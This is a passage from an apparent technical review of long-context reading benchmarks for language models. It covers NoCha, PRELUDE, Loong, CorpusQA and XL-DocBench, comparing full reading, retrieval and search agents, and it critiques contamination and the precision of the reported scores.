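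The benchmark has only 36 questions about 30 stories, so these figures are much less precise than they look. A score of 90.6% equals 29 right answers out of 32, which suggests that only 32 questions counted at that length and that the two models were three questions apart. A model that is right 91% of the time would answer all 32 correctly about once in 20 attempts, so the 100% shows that o3 was very good at this, but not that the problem was solved.

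### Answering without the book

Famous novels are a poor test of reading if a model can already answer questions about them from its training data. Those out of copyright are free online, along with study guides, reviews and plot summaries. NarrativeQA is especially prone to this problem because workers wrote its questions from Wikipedia summaries, which are probably in the training data of any model trained on Wikipedia.

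The usual check is to ask the questions without the book. On NovelQA, GPT-4 got 34.3% of the written answers right without the novel and 46.9% with it. On four-option multiple-choice questions, it scored 60.9% without the novel and 71.8% with it. Claude 2.1 depended more on the text, and its score on written answers rose from 22.4% to 46.0% when it had the novel.

So the novel added only about 13 points to GPT-4's written score. GPT-4 may have found the evidence for more than 13% of the questions, since it may also have found passages for answers it already knew, but the other 34 points can't count as evidence of reading. The poor results for late evidence make the 13 points harder to interpret, because GPT-4 was missing the ends of many novels and might have gained more with the full text.

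Wang and colleagues reply that they chose questions about small details, which summaries and film versions tend to leave out. They also keep the reference answers private so that later models can't learn them. Both measures help, and scores are higher with the book than without it, which shows that the text matters. But GPT-4 could still answer a third of the questions from memory, and models trained since then have probably seen more writing about these novels. Copyright offers little protection either, because people have written a lot online about well-known books such as *Murder on the Orient Express*.

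Gupta and colleagues seem to have avoided the problem in NovelHopQA. Without any text, no model correctly answered more than 7% of the one-paragraph questions or 2% of the four-paragraph ones. The questions are about arbitrary paragraphs, which are harder to remember than the plot. However, the models received only the question, apparently without the book's title, and a question about what "she" found in an attic is impossible to answer without knowing which novel it comes from. A model given 64,000 tokens of the novel can recognise the book and may then remember more, so the test probably understates the role of memory.

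Hamilton and colleagues tested models with only the title and author. The models' summaries scored about a third lower than with the full text, and their answers about characters' locations scored close to zero. Their estimates of how much time passes were just as good without the novel, so that task is almost no test of reading.

*∞Bench* (2024), a collection of tests on texts of over 100,000 tokens, makes memory of a novel less useful by replacing the names of main characters and other prominent names with unrelated ones. A model can then no longer recall a fact by a character's name, although it may still recognise a famous plot. NoCha uses recently published novels instead.

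## NoCha: true and false claims about whole novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduces NoCha, short for "a novel challenge". For this benchmark, 23 people wrote claims about books they had already read. Most of the books are recent, because a model can't remember a novel that came out after its developers collected the training data. Of the 67 books, 33 came out in 2023, 30 came out in 2024 and four are classics. They average 127,000 tokens, and the longest has 336,000.

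For most pairs, the annotator wrote a true claim and then a false one about the same event or character, changing only what made it false. For the other 30% or so, a language model supplied one claim and the annotator wrote the other. The 1,001 pairs, about 15 per book, cost $3,330.

One pair of claims on the NoCha web page concerns Robert Jackson Bennett's fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her specialist skills, can't identify what kind of portal a certain key opens. The false claim is that she uses those skills to identify it. She fails because the "key" is the cure for a poison.

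A model receives the whole book and one claim, explains its reasoning in a paragraph, and answers "true" or "false". It judges the other claim in the pair separately, and gets credit only if both answers are right. Random guessing would therefore score 25% on average. A model that always answers "false" gets half the claims right but none of the pairs.

In the Nusis pair, both claims mention that the key came from a wooden chest belonging to a character called Rona. One model objected that the key hadn't come from there when judging the true claim, but raised no such objection when judging the false one. Scoring each claim separately would have given the model half credit, even though its two readings contradict each other.

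### The 2024 results

Karpinska and colleagues tested six proprietary models. The table gives percentages, except for the number of pairs each model answered.

| Model | Pairs answered | Pairs right | Right on the 354 shared pairs | True claims right | False claims right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 617 | 55.8 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 937 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 82.2 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 514 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 59.7 | 83.7 |
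| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 937 | 41.0 | 40.7 | 55.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 617 | 40.2 | 40.1 | 57.2 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 515 | 34.2 | 35.0 | 51.7 | 78.1 |

The models answered different numbers of pairs because the longer books didn't fit the GPT and Claude context windows, and the Gemini models refused to judge nearly half of the claims, probably over copyright. The models can be compared fairly only on the 354 pairs that all six answered.

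All five open-weight models scored below the 25% expected by chance. The best, Command R, scored 22.5%. A model can score below chance by giving the same answer to both claims in a pair, which is easy to do when the claims are nearly identical. Gemma-10M, a small model, labeled 78% of the true claims correctly but only 19% of the false ones, and got both claims right in 7.5% of pairs.

Luck probably explains little of GPT-4o's score. The published counts imply that it got both claims right in 344 pairs, gave the same answer to both in 258, and got both wrong in only 15. Random guessing would get both wrong about as often as both right, so it would account for about 15 of the 344 pairs.

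Readers who knew the books but hadn't written the claims did far better, agreeing with the original label on 148 of 152 claims, or 97.4%. The comparable figure for GPT-4o is about 77%, its accuracy on single claims, rather than 55.8%, its accuracy on pairs. Karpinska and colleagues also report that readers judged 72 of 76 pairs correctly, or 95%, but they describe disagreements in only two pairs, which would make the count 74. In one of those two, the reader was wrong about whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three, a detail the book mentions once.

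### The whole book compared with a keyword search

Karpinska and colleagues also gave GPT-4o excerpts of about 285 words, chosen by BM25, a standard keyword search. On the shared pairs, it scored 28.9% with the five best excerpts, 46.5% with 25, 51.0% with 50 and 58.2% with the whole book. With 50 excerpts, about 17% of a book on average, GPT-4o scored only seven points lower than with the whole book and about the same as Claude 3 Opus with whole books.

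GPT-4o's scores on all pairs with and without retrieval aren't comparable, because only with retrieval could it answer claims about books too long for its context window. It did surprisingly well on those claims, getting 44 of 64 pairs right for books over 180,000 tokens. But those pairs come from only five books, and their claims may have been easy to look up.

Retrieval also changed which mistakes GPT-4o made. With five excerpts, it rejected 90% of the false claims but accepted only 34% of the true ones. As with Qasper's unanswerable questions, missing evidence can lead to a right answer, because a model that finds no support for a claim tends to call it false. GPT-4o with five excerpts would have scored 62% on single claims, but it judged both claims in a pair correctly only 28% of the time, which shows how little it could verify.

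### Claims that need the whole book

In NoCha's best-known result, models did better on claims they could check from a sentence or two (59.8%) than on claims that needed the whole book (41.6%). These figures come from a small part of the dataset. Four readers labelled 121 pairs from eight books by how much text a person would need to judge both claims: one or two consecutive sentences, a passage of up to three or four paragraphs, or evidence scattered through the book.

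| Evidence needed | Pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 59.8% | 8 of 13 | 11 of 15 |
| A longer passage | 48 | 47.6% | 22 of 34 | 22 of 48 |
| The whole book | 58 | 41.6% | 21 of 44 | 24 of 58 |

The 59.8% comes from 82 answers that six models gave to the same 15 pairs. If a single model got nine of 15 pairs right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. Adding five more models reduces this uncertainty less than adding answers to different pairs would, because a few unusually easy pairs would raise all six models' scores.

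Much of the gap also comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got 12 of 13 sentence pairs right but only 10 of 23 whole-book pairs. The other five models scored 53.6% on sentence pairs and 41.4% on whole-book pairs, so excluding Gemini shrinks the gap from 18 points to 12. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 46% on both kinds.

All six models did at least slightly better on the sentence pairs, so the direction of the result is probably right, but its size is much less certain. The comparison between passage pairs and whole-book pairs is based on far more data and shows a gap of only six points.

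Even a reliable gap wouldn't show that the models had missed passages, because a claim about a character's motives over a whole novel may need more inference than a claim about the length of an engagement. Karpinska and colleagues didn't mark where the evidence was, since a novel may hint at the same fact in several places and a reader can't be sure of finding them all. NoCha therefore has no setting that gives models only the evidence, and no measure of how scattered the evidence is.

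In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) provide some independent evidence that NoCha claims need more than one passage. They used the public part of NoCha, which covers the four classics. GPT-4o judged 73.8% of single claims correctly with 20 retrieved passages, but 57.4% with only the one it considered most useful. On ∞Bench's multiple-choice questions about novels, the same change lowered its score only from 85% to 84%. GPT-4o may sometimes have picked the wrong passage on NoCha, but the contrast suggests that those claims draw on more of the book.

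### One story, or the whole collection

Four of the books are collections of short stories or essays, so Karpinska and colleagues could directly test the effect of extra text. They asked models about the same claims twice, once with only the relevant story (8,500 tokens on average) and once with the whole collection (81,000 to 129,000 tokens). The table compares results on the pairs that each model answered in both conditions, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

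| Model | Pairs | Story only | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51 | 70.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69 | 63.8 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43 | 55.8 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51 | 54.9 | 39.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 50.7 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44 | 40.9 | 40.9 |

The extra text lowered the scores of the GPT and Claude models, as it did in Hamilton and colleagues' tests on novels. Claude 3 Opus lost 26 points, while the two Gemini models lost almost nothing. Even with only the story, every model failed on at least 29% of the pairs. These claims need one story at most, and a good part of their difficulty comes from something other than searching a long book.

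Results for whole novels also suggest that length isn't the main problem. GPT-4o's accuracy on a book had almost no correlation with the book's length (−0.02), although the books it could read were all under about 130,000 tokens. The type of story mattered more. The six models averaged 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, such as fantasy. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely on general knowledge when a story takes place in the real world, but have to learn the rules of an invented world from the text. Some annotators may also have written harder claims about fantasy novels.

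### Right answers with wrong reasons

Pairs make it harder to get credit for a misreading, but they don't rule it out. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for seven books that they had read themselves. They looked only at cases where the model had given the right label:

| Model | Wrong explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 13 of 77 | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 69 | 21.7% |
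| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 27 of 60 | 45.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27 of 41 | 65.9% |

One claim about Benjamin Stevenson's *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect* is that the narrator gives no hint of how the first victim dies until chapter 11. GPT-4o correctly called it false, but cited a bloody handprint and a dripping murder weapon from the prologue. The narrator mentions these as things that mystery novels usually put in a prologue, and the first victim in this novel dies of poison. The real hint, which GPT-4o evidently missed, is a remark that the idea for the book came from a drink with the victim.

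Models can easily label a false claim correctly for the wrong reason, because any supposed error leads to the right label. One false claim describes a character in Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* as Trey's cousin, when he is Sonya's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted that part but rejected the claim on the grounds that the character wasn't actively trying to solve the mystery. If the true version of the claim also says that he gets involved in the mystery, the same objection would lead the model to reject that version too, and it would get no credit for the pair.

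A model's explanation doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer. The prompt asked for the explanation first, but Claude 3 Opus gave its verdict in the opening sentence 68% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. When the verdict came first, the explanation may have been a justification for an answer the model had already chosen. A wrong explanation therefore casts doubt on whether the model used the right evidence, but doesn't prove that the model never found that evidence.

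### Scores since 2024

OpenAI's o1-preview has the highest score found on the full benchmark, 67.4%, about 12 points above GPT-4o. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reported it as the best result at the time. The two models' scores may not cover the same claims, since Karpinska and colleagues were already adding books in 2024. No full NoCha scores were found for models released later in 2025 or in 2026, so it is unknown how close current models are to human readers.

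Pham and colleagues wanted to teach small models to check claims about books. Human annotators were too expensive, at $1.70 per claim, so the researchers had language models write the training claims. When they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a whole book and asked for claims with explanations, only 27% of the 52 claims they checked were free of errors. The most common error was citing the wrong chapters as evidence.

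Models wrote better claims when they first condensed each book into a summary and an outline of every chapter, and then worked from those. Of 66 claims made this way, 83% had no errors, and each cost about five cents. The training set had 16,000 claims about older books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and each claim came with reasoning that pointed to the relevant chapters.

Training nearly doubled Llama 3.1 8B's score on NoCha, from 16.5% to 32.2%, and raised Qwen2.5 7B's from 24.1% to 32.4%. These are large gains for small models, but the final scores are only about seven points above chance. The trained Llama scored 76.0% on new model-written claims of the same kind. Pham and colleagues think it did worse on NoCha because people write claims about small details that a chapter outline leaves out.

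Their training experiments also cast doubt on whether the models had learned to combine distant passages. They trained one model only on claims about events within a single chapter, and another only on claims that combined events from two or more chapters. The first did modestly better, even at judging claims that spanned chapters. Practice at finding the right chapter and reading it closely may have helped more than practice at connecting chapters, at least for models this small.

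NoCha no longer works as a test of reading for the four classics. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly judged 80.2% of the claims about them without being given the books, where chance is 50%. They call this public part "largely conquered". This result doesn't show that models have mastered the other 63 books, whose claims the researchers keep private. But the newest of those books dates from mid-2024, and contamination becomes more likely as developers train on later text.

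### PRELUDE: does an invented past fit the novel?

Yu and colleagues tried to keep models from answering from memory by asking about events that don't appear in the novels. For PRELUDE, they had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o write prequels describing earlier experiences of 40 supporting characters in 13 novels. Four annotators then judged whether each prequel was consistent with the book, working on novels they had read several times. The set has 795 prequels, and the novels average 408,000 tokens.

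In one prequel, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, goes to Goa and studies an Indian medical text, which becomes the basis for his expertise in poisons. The annotators rejected the prequel, mainly because Faria never shows any such expertise in the novel. A reader has to know everything Faria does to establish this, because there is no single passage that a search step could find to prove it.

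Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the prequels need evidence from several parts of the book. That matches the share left after removing the 94 prequels with a single contradicting detail, such as a wrong birthplace. The rest include all 434 consistent prequels, which is reasonable because a reader can't rule out a contradiction without considering the whole story. So the 88% reflects the type of judgement required, not measured distances between marked passages. Among the prequels that contradict the book, 74% have no single contradicting detail.

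Three other readers answered 100 of the questions, and Yu and colleagues checked whether the best systems reached their answers by valid reasoning. In the table, the three language models' answer scores are averages of three runs, while the reasoning scores come from the most accurate run.

| System | Right answers (%) | Right answers with valid reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82 | 79 |
| OpenAI Deep Research, searching the web | 63 | 51 |
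| DeepSeek-R1, no book | 65 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retrieved passages | 66 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no book | 69 | 43 |

The language models trailed people by 13 to 17 points on answers but by at least 32 on reasoning. Deep Research, an agent that searches repeatedly and writes a report, trailed by 28 on reasoning. Guessing could account for most of the right answers that came with bad reasoning. A model that reasoned correctly about 43 of 100 prequels and flipped a coin for the other 57 would score about 72%, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. PRELUDE has no pairs to filter out such guesses, so its answer scores make the models look better than they are.

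A more serious limitation of the experiment as a test of long reading is that no model received a whole novel. The models worked either from memory or from 40 retrieved passages, about 20,000 tokens or 5% of an average book. The passages didn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 69% to 63% when it had them, partly because it rejected more of the consistent prequels. Yu and colleagues noticed that models with passages tended to focus on minor or debatable inconsistencies.

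The missing 95% of the book could explain some of these failures, and poor reasoning could explain others. Running the same questions with the full text would help separate the two. No results from such a test were found, nor were any PRELUDE scores for newer models.

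## Loong: reading every document compared with retrieving passages

*Leave No Document Behind* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares reading every document with retrieving passages, which the PRELUDE researchers couldn't do because they never gave a model a whole novel. The paper's benchmark, Loong, has 1,600 questions, each with an average of about 11 related documents. The documents are company financial reports, Chinese court judgments or research papers, nearly all from 2024.

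Older multi-document tests often hide one relevant text among irrelevant ones. In most Loong questions, several documents each supply part of the answer. If a question asks for the cash holdings of every company in order, leaving out one report makes the list incomplete.

There are four tasks:

- Locating (250 questions): only one document has the answer, such as which judgment concerns endangering public security. The others are similar but irrelevant.
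- Comparison (300): the model puts values from several documents in order, finds the highest or lowest, or picks out those within a given range.
- Clustering (641): the model sorts documents into groups, such as companies with more or fewer than 10 million shares, or papers that cite a given paper and papers it cites.
- Chain of reasoning (409): the model follows links between documents, such as the longest chain in which each paper cites the one before.

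The rule that no document can be left out has exceptions. It doesn't apply to locating questions, and a model can name the company with the highest assets after reading only that company's report, although it would be guessing that the other companies had less.

The questions fall into four length bands: 10,000–50,000 tokens, 50,000–100,000, 100,000–200,000 and 200,000–250,000. For the financial questions, GPT-4o first extracted key figures from each report, and the researchers wrote questions from those figures instead of from the full text. People then reviewed the questions, but any extraction error they missed would have led to a wrong reference answer.

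GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it from 1 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. Wang and colleagues report both the average score and the share of answers that scored 100. The share of perfect scores is a better measure of whether a model found all the evidence, because a list with one company missing can still get a good partial score.

### A comparison question, step by step

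One question asks for the "Cash and Cash Equivalents" of three companies in ascending order. Their reports contain these figures:

| Company | What the report gives | Amount in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Group Holdings | $4,003, in thousands | 4,003,000 |
| General Enterprise Ventures | $549,755 in cash, and no cash equivalents | 549,755 |
| Broad Street Realty | $14,631, in thousands | 14,631,000 |

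The model has to find all three figures, convert them to the same unit and sort them. The right order is General Enterprise, Arena, Broad Street. If a model finds all three figures but ignores "in thousands", it puts General Enterprise last, which is an error in reasoning. Overlooking Broad Street is an error in finding evidence, and a model that makes it still gets the other two in the right order.

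The question is also hard for a search step because financial reports mention cash many times. The search isn't required to return one passage per company, so the five closest matches could all come from Broad Street's report.

### The 2024 results

The table gives the percentage of answers that got full marks from the three best models:

| Model | Locating | Comparison | Clustering | Chain of reasoning | All |
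|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56 | 27 | 9 | 37 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 28 | 9 | 28 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 35 | 7 | 25 | 23 |

The average scores were much higher, at 55, 53 and 49 out of 100, because many answers were partly right.

Scores also fell with length, but part of the fall comes from short context windows. When the documents didn't all fit, the researchers left some out. This is the percentage of perfect answers in each length band:

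| Model | Context window | 10,000–50,000 | 50,000–100,000 | 100,000–200,000 | 200,000–250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 34 | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 44 | 29 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 37 | 24 | 19 | 8 |

In the longest band, GPT-4o could process only about half of the text, while Gemini 1.5 Pro could process all of it. Gemini's overall result barely changed beyond 50,000 tokens, but its share of perfect answers on clustering fell from 23% in the shortest band to zero in the longest. This drop isn't necessarily due to missed evidence, because longer inputs tend to have more documents to sort and one misplaced document rules out a perfect answer.

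### Why a few passages are not enough

Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o only the passages that a search step ranked highest. The fairest comparison is in the 50,000–100,000 band, where GPT-4o could read everything. The table shows the percentage of perfect answers there, using the better of two search models:

| Task | All documents | 5 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | 72 | 43 | 46 |
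| Comparison | 40 | 28 | 39 |
| Clustering | 11 | 4 | 12 |
| Chain of reasoning | 34 | 4 | 21 |
| All | 29 | 14 | 24 |

Five passages can cover at most five documents, so a model can't answer most clustering and chain questions from them. Comparison questions are less affected, probably because more than half of those in this band ask for the highest or lowest value. A model can get those right if the passages happen to include the company with that value.

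Retrieving more passages helps, but they still tend to come from a few documents. On the financial questions, the top ten passages included at least one from every document only about 20% of the time, and the top 50 did so about 60% of the time. Coverage of the evidence must be lower, since a passage from the right report may not contain the right figure.

Missing passages don't fully explain the results. Given 50 retrieved passages, GPT-4o did as well on comparison and clustering as when it read every document, but far worse on locating, which needs only one document. It may have been unable to tell which document each passage came from. For example, a paragraph about a crime doesn't help much if the answer has to be "Judgment Document 5" and the paragraph no longer carries that label.

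Retrieval beat full reading overall only in the two longest bands, and only narrowly. At best, 21% of its answers were perfect in the 100,000–200,000 band, compared with 19% for full reading, and 9% compared with 7% in the longest band. Many of these inputs didn't fit in GPT-4o's window, and retrieval could reach the text that full reading left out.

### What HMARS shows about incomplete evidence

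In *HMARS*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence a search step misses when the evidence is spread out. They had GPT-5.1 write questions about 29 documents of 20,000 to 120,000 tokens and list the supporting passages. The final 195 questions have an average of 8.6 supporting chunks of 1,024 tokens each. When the search step returned as many chunks as a question needed, its mean recall was 0.34, or roughly three of the 8.6 supporting chunks.

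This figure is low partly by design. The researchers kept only questions with a recall of at most 0.5, so it can't show how often retrieval fails on ordinary questions. It is more useful to see what the missing chunks did to the answers. The accuracy figures here are calculated from the scores for each question type, and GPT-5.1 wrote the answers in every case:

| Input | Supporting chunks included (%) | Correct answers (%) |
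|---|---|---|
| 10 retrieved chunks | 33 | 63 |
| 20 retrieved chunks | 57 | 76 |
| Pages chosen by HMARS | 99 | 79 |
| Whole document | 100 | 69 |

With a third of the supporting chunks, GPT-5.1 answered 63% of the questions correctly. Going from 57% of the chunks to nearly all of them raised its accuracy by only three points. Many of the chunks were probably not essential. The instructions were to write questions based on three to five facts, so 8.6 chunks must include some repetition or background. The model that judged the answers may also have accepted incomplete ones.

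GPT-5.1 gave 15 fewer correct answers with the whole document than with 20 chunks, even though the whole document contained all the evidence. It must have overlooked some of what it was given or reasoned less well with so much text.

HMARS gets its high recall by checking every part of the document. A small model summarises each region of up to 16,000 tokens. A larger model uses the summaries to suggest what to look for, then selects pages from every region. GPT-5.1 reads only the selected pages, about 13,000 tokens in total. Ordinary retrieval compares each chunk with the question separately, so it can miss a chunk that matters only because of something elsewhere in the document.

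Results on Loong also favour systems that read every document. In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on the three longer bands, nearly all with the same small Qwen3.5 model. The table shows the percentage of perfect answers for three of them. RAPTOR searches a collection of passages and summaries. CodeAgent writes and runs code to explore the documents. R3Con, the researchers' own system, summarises every document with the question in mind, summarises each one again using the other summaries, and then organises the facts into a table or similar structure.

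| System | Locating | Comparison | Clustering | Chain of reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 51 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| CodeAgent | 64 | 45 | 13 | 23 | 29 |
| R3Con | 66 | 50 | 23 | 34 | 37 |

RAPTOR is reasonably good at locating tasks but almost useless for clustering and chain-of-reasoning tasks. Three other retrieval systems showed the same pattern. Removing R3Con's summaries lowered its overall result from 37% to 24%. The researchers didn't test the Qwen model with all the documents in its input, so these results don't show how R3Con compares with full reading.

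### LongBench v2 and AA-LCR

Two newer benchmarks also use long real documents. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) contains 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. About 60% concern one or more documents, and the rest cover material such as code, long conversations and tables. The researchers sent a question back for revision if three models all got it right or if a human expert solved it within three minutes. Experts averaged 53.7%, but they could give up after 15 minutes. The best model in 2024, o1-preview, scored 57.7%.

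AA-LCR has 100 questions on sets of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, had students write questions that need information from several documents. People got 40% to 60% right on their first attempt, and OpenAI's o3 led at launch with 69%. On the current version, Kimi K3 (Max) leads with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-LCR v1.1*), but that difference is too small to be meaningful with 100 questions.

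The highest recent LongBench v2 score found is 72.6%, from a study in which GPT-5.6 Sol searched the texts instead of reading them in full.

### Searching files instead of reading them

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) save each long input as text files. The model, acting as an agent, gets the question and the file names, then issues one command at a time. It usually searches for a name or phrase, then reads a window of at most 8,000 characters around a promising match. If that isn't enough, it tries synonyms or related terms.

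The commands and their results build up in the model's context window. When they reach a threshold, such as 12,000 tokens, the model writes a short recap of what it has found and what it still has to do. A new conversation then starts with only the instructions, the question and the recap. The files stay available, so the model can check them again.

One Loong question is about how three research papers cite one another. The agent searched two of them for "OpenMoE", a name from the title of the third, and found it in a reference list. It then read the first 1,000 characters of the citing paper to confirm its title. These two steps were enough to establish that citation, though the three papers total about 138,000 characters.

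Belcak and colleagues compared this method with a baseline that received the full input, testing two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on seven benchmarks. Besides those already described, they used Counting-Stars, which scatters 32 numbers through a text, and BABILong, which hides short facts in books and asks questions that combine them. The agent could view at most 16,000 tokens at once, or 48,000 on the plain needle test. All figures are percentages except Loong's average score, which is out of 100.

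| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, baseline | Opus 4.5, searching | GPT-5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol, searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loong, average score | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| Loong, perfect answers | 38.9 | 53.4 | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| Plain needle test | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER, recall | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
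| Counting-Stars, exact answers | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

Searching scored higher in every comparison except with Opus 4.5 on LongBench v2, where the results were practically tied. On Loong, raising the agent's limit to 32,000 or 48,000 tokens made little difference, and the share of perfect answers stayed between 52% and 54% for both models.

The baselines are weaker than they look, though. BABILong has 550 questions at five lengths, up to a million tokens. If the questions are split evenly across lengths, the longest texts alone total 110 million tokens, but each baseline processed only about 70 million in total. The baseline models were therefore probably given shortened texts. Opus 4.5 also has a 200,000-token window, too small for the RULER texts of 256,000 and 500,000 tokens. Much of the gain on these tests may come from searching the whole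 text instead of reading only part of it.

The LongBench v2 baseline has a different problem because its models were probably searching the texts too, just without the recaps. That would explain the near-tie. The texts average 104,000 words, and the whole set comes to about 70 million tokens, but the baselines read only 17.6 million new tokens with Opus 4.5 and 9.1 million with GPT-5.6 Sol. Truncating the longest texts to fit the context window wouldn't bring the total that low.

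On AA-LCR and Loong, the token counts are consistent with the models having received the full documents, except for the longest Loong inputs, which don't fit in Opus 4.5's window. But on Loong, the baseline runs produced only about 190 output tokens per question with Opus 4.5 and 60 with GPT-5.6 Sol, while the agents produced about 4,200 and 8,600. A model that has to sort 11 companies in 60 tokens can't write down their figures first. The agents' advantage may therefore come from having more tokens to work through the question rather than from reading less.

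A model can do well on Loong without being able to read 200,000 tokens at once, since Opus 4.5 got its best results with only a small part of that in view. A Loong score therefore reflects both the model and its reading method, and two scores are comparable only if the method is the same. The score is still useful evidence of whether a system can collect scattered facts, and the best system here answered only 54% of the questions perfectly.

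Searching also suits these documents because companies use standard labels for their figures and papers cite one another by title. A search has much less to match in a novel, and on NoCha GPT-4o did better with the whole book than with 50 excerpts. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that a long context may still help with some tasks. They didn't test the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and no Loong scores for them have turned up.

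### Collections too large for any context window

Some collections are too long for any current model to read at once. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains sets of documents about companies, universities and real estate. The sets come in four sizes, of up to about 128,000, 1 million, 4 million and 10 million tokens, with 329 questions for each size. One question asks which companies have higher basic than diluted earnings per share, so a system has to find two figures for every company.

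As in SciTrek, the researchers put the facts in a database and calculated the answers from it. For documents without ready-made data, three models extracted each value several times, and the researchers kept only values with a clear majority. They then tested three ways of reading with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The memory agent reads the collection one piece at a time, updates a set of notes of fixed size, and answers from the notes alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

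| Collection size (tokens) | Full reading | Memory agent | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 80.2 | 67.6 | 55.9 |
| 1 million | 50.7 | 45.0 | 17.4 |
| 4 million | Too long | 22.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 million | Too long | 11.1 | 1.2 |

Reading every document in full worked best wherever it was possible. Retrieval could hardly succeed on the two largest collection sizes, because in most subject areas it returned fewer passages than there were documents. The memory agent reads every document, but it has to select what to keep before reading later ones, and its notes don't get longer as the collection grows.

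People struggle with these questions too. An expert with 90 minutes per question got nine of 12 right at 128,000 tokens and six of 12 at 1 million, but none at the larger sizes.

Theologitis and colleagues report newer results for the 1-million-token collections. R3Con answered 70.6% of questions correctly with the small Qwen3.5 model, while four retrieval systems scored between 9% and 12%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 70% with Claude Sonnet 5 when given only a folder of the documents. Two other agents that also explored the documents with code scored only 24% and 27% with the Qwen model. It seems that only a strong model can work out its own way of searching, whereas R3Con's fixed steps let a weaker one do as well for about a quarter of the cost. No newer scores were found for the 4-million and 10-million-token collections.

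## XL-DocBench: evidence pages in very long professional documents

Loong and CorpusQA spread the evidence over many documents. Most questions in XL-DocBench concern one very long document, and experts have marked the pages that support each answer. Researchers could use these labels to tell whether a system missed a page or misused one it had found.

For *XL-DocBench*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 331 documents from law, finance, engineering, medicine, science and literature. The documents average 297 pages, or about 227,000 tokens, and the longest has 2,062 pages. Of the 1,519 questions, 165 concern several related documents, which together total up to 2,303 pages. For 218 questions, the documents contain no answer, and the correct response is to say so.

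The experts marked an average of 2.3 pages per question, and more than one page for 72.6% of the questions. These pages are usually close together, with a median span of seven pages from first to last in documents with a median length of 211 pages. The span exceeds 255 pages for only 5% of the questions, and the widest is 1,002 pages. A typical question therefore tests whether a system can find one small region of a very long document, and only a minority test whether it can find evidence on pages far apart.

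### From a document tree to a question

The researchers turned each document into a tree, with pages as its leaves and a summary for each section above them. A model read the summaries of several sections and proposed a question that should need all of them. A judging model then checked whether it could still answer the question with each section left out in turn. If it could, the researchers dropped the question. For each remaining question, the model moved down the tree one level at a time and rewrote the question with more concrete details. It also drafted an answer, likely evidence and a scoring rule.

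Automatic filters then removed questions with artifacts, such as meaningless arithmetic or references to the tree. The filter that rejected the most questions gave a judging model each question without any document and discarded those whose answers the model could work out.

Finally, 194 experts answered the questions again using the full documents. They marked the supporting pages and quotes, and repaired or rejected faulty items. This left 2,104 of the 3,550 candidates. The researchers then dropped 585 of these as too easy, so the low scores on this benchmark are partly by design.

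For questions in the final set, the models proposed an average of 9.1 evidence pages each, about four times as many as the experts marked. The experts marked only one page for 27% of the questions, even though the earlier check was supposed to ensure that each question needed several sections. That check worked on whole sections, so it couldn't rule out that a single page contained the full answer.

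The experts also missed some faulty items. The dataset's page, *XL DocBench*, includes a question that reads in full, "Across INTRODUCTION, THE ESSENTIAL MEDICINES CONCEPT?" Another question has a reference answer that breaks off in the middle of a list. It isn't clear how common such items are, but no system can answer them by getting better at reading the documents.

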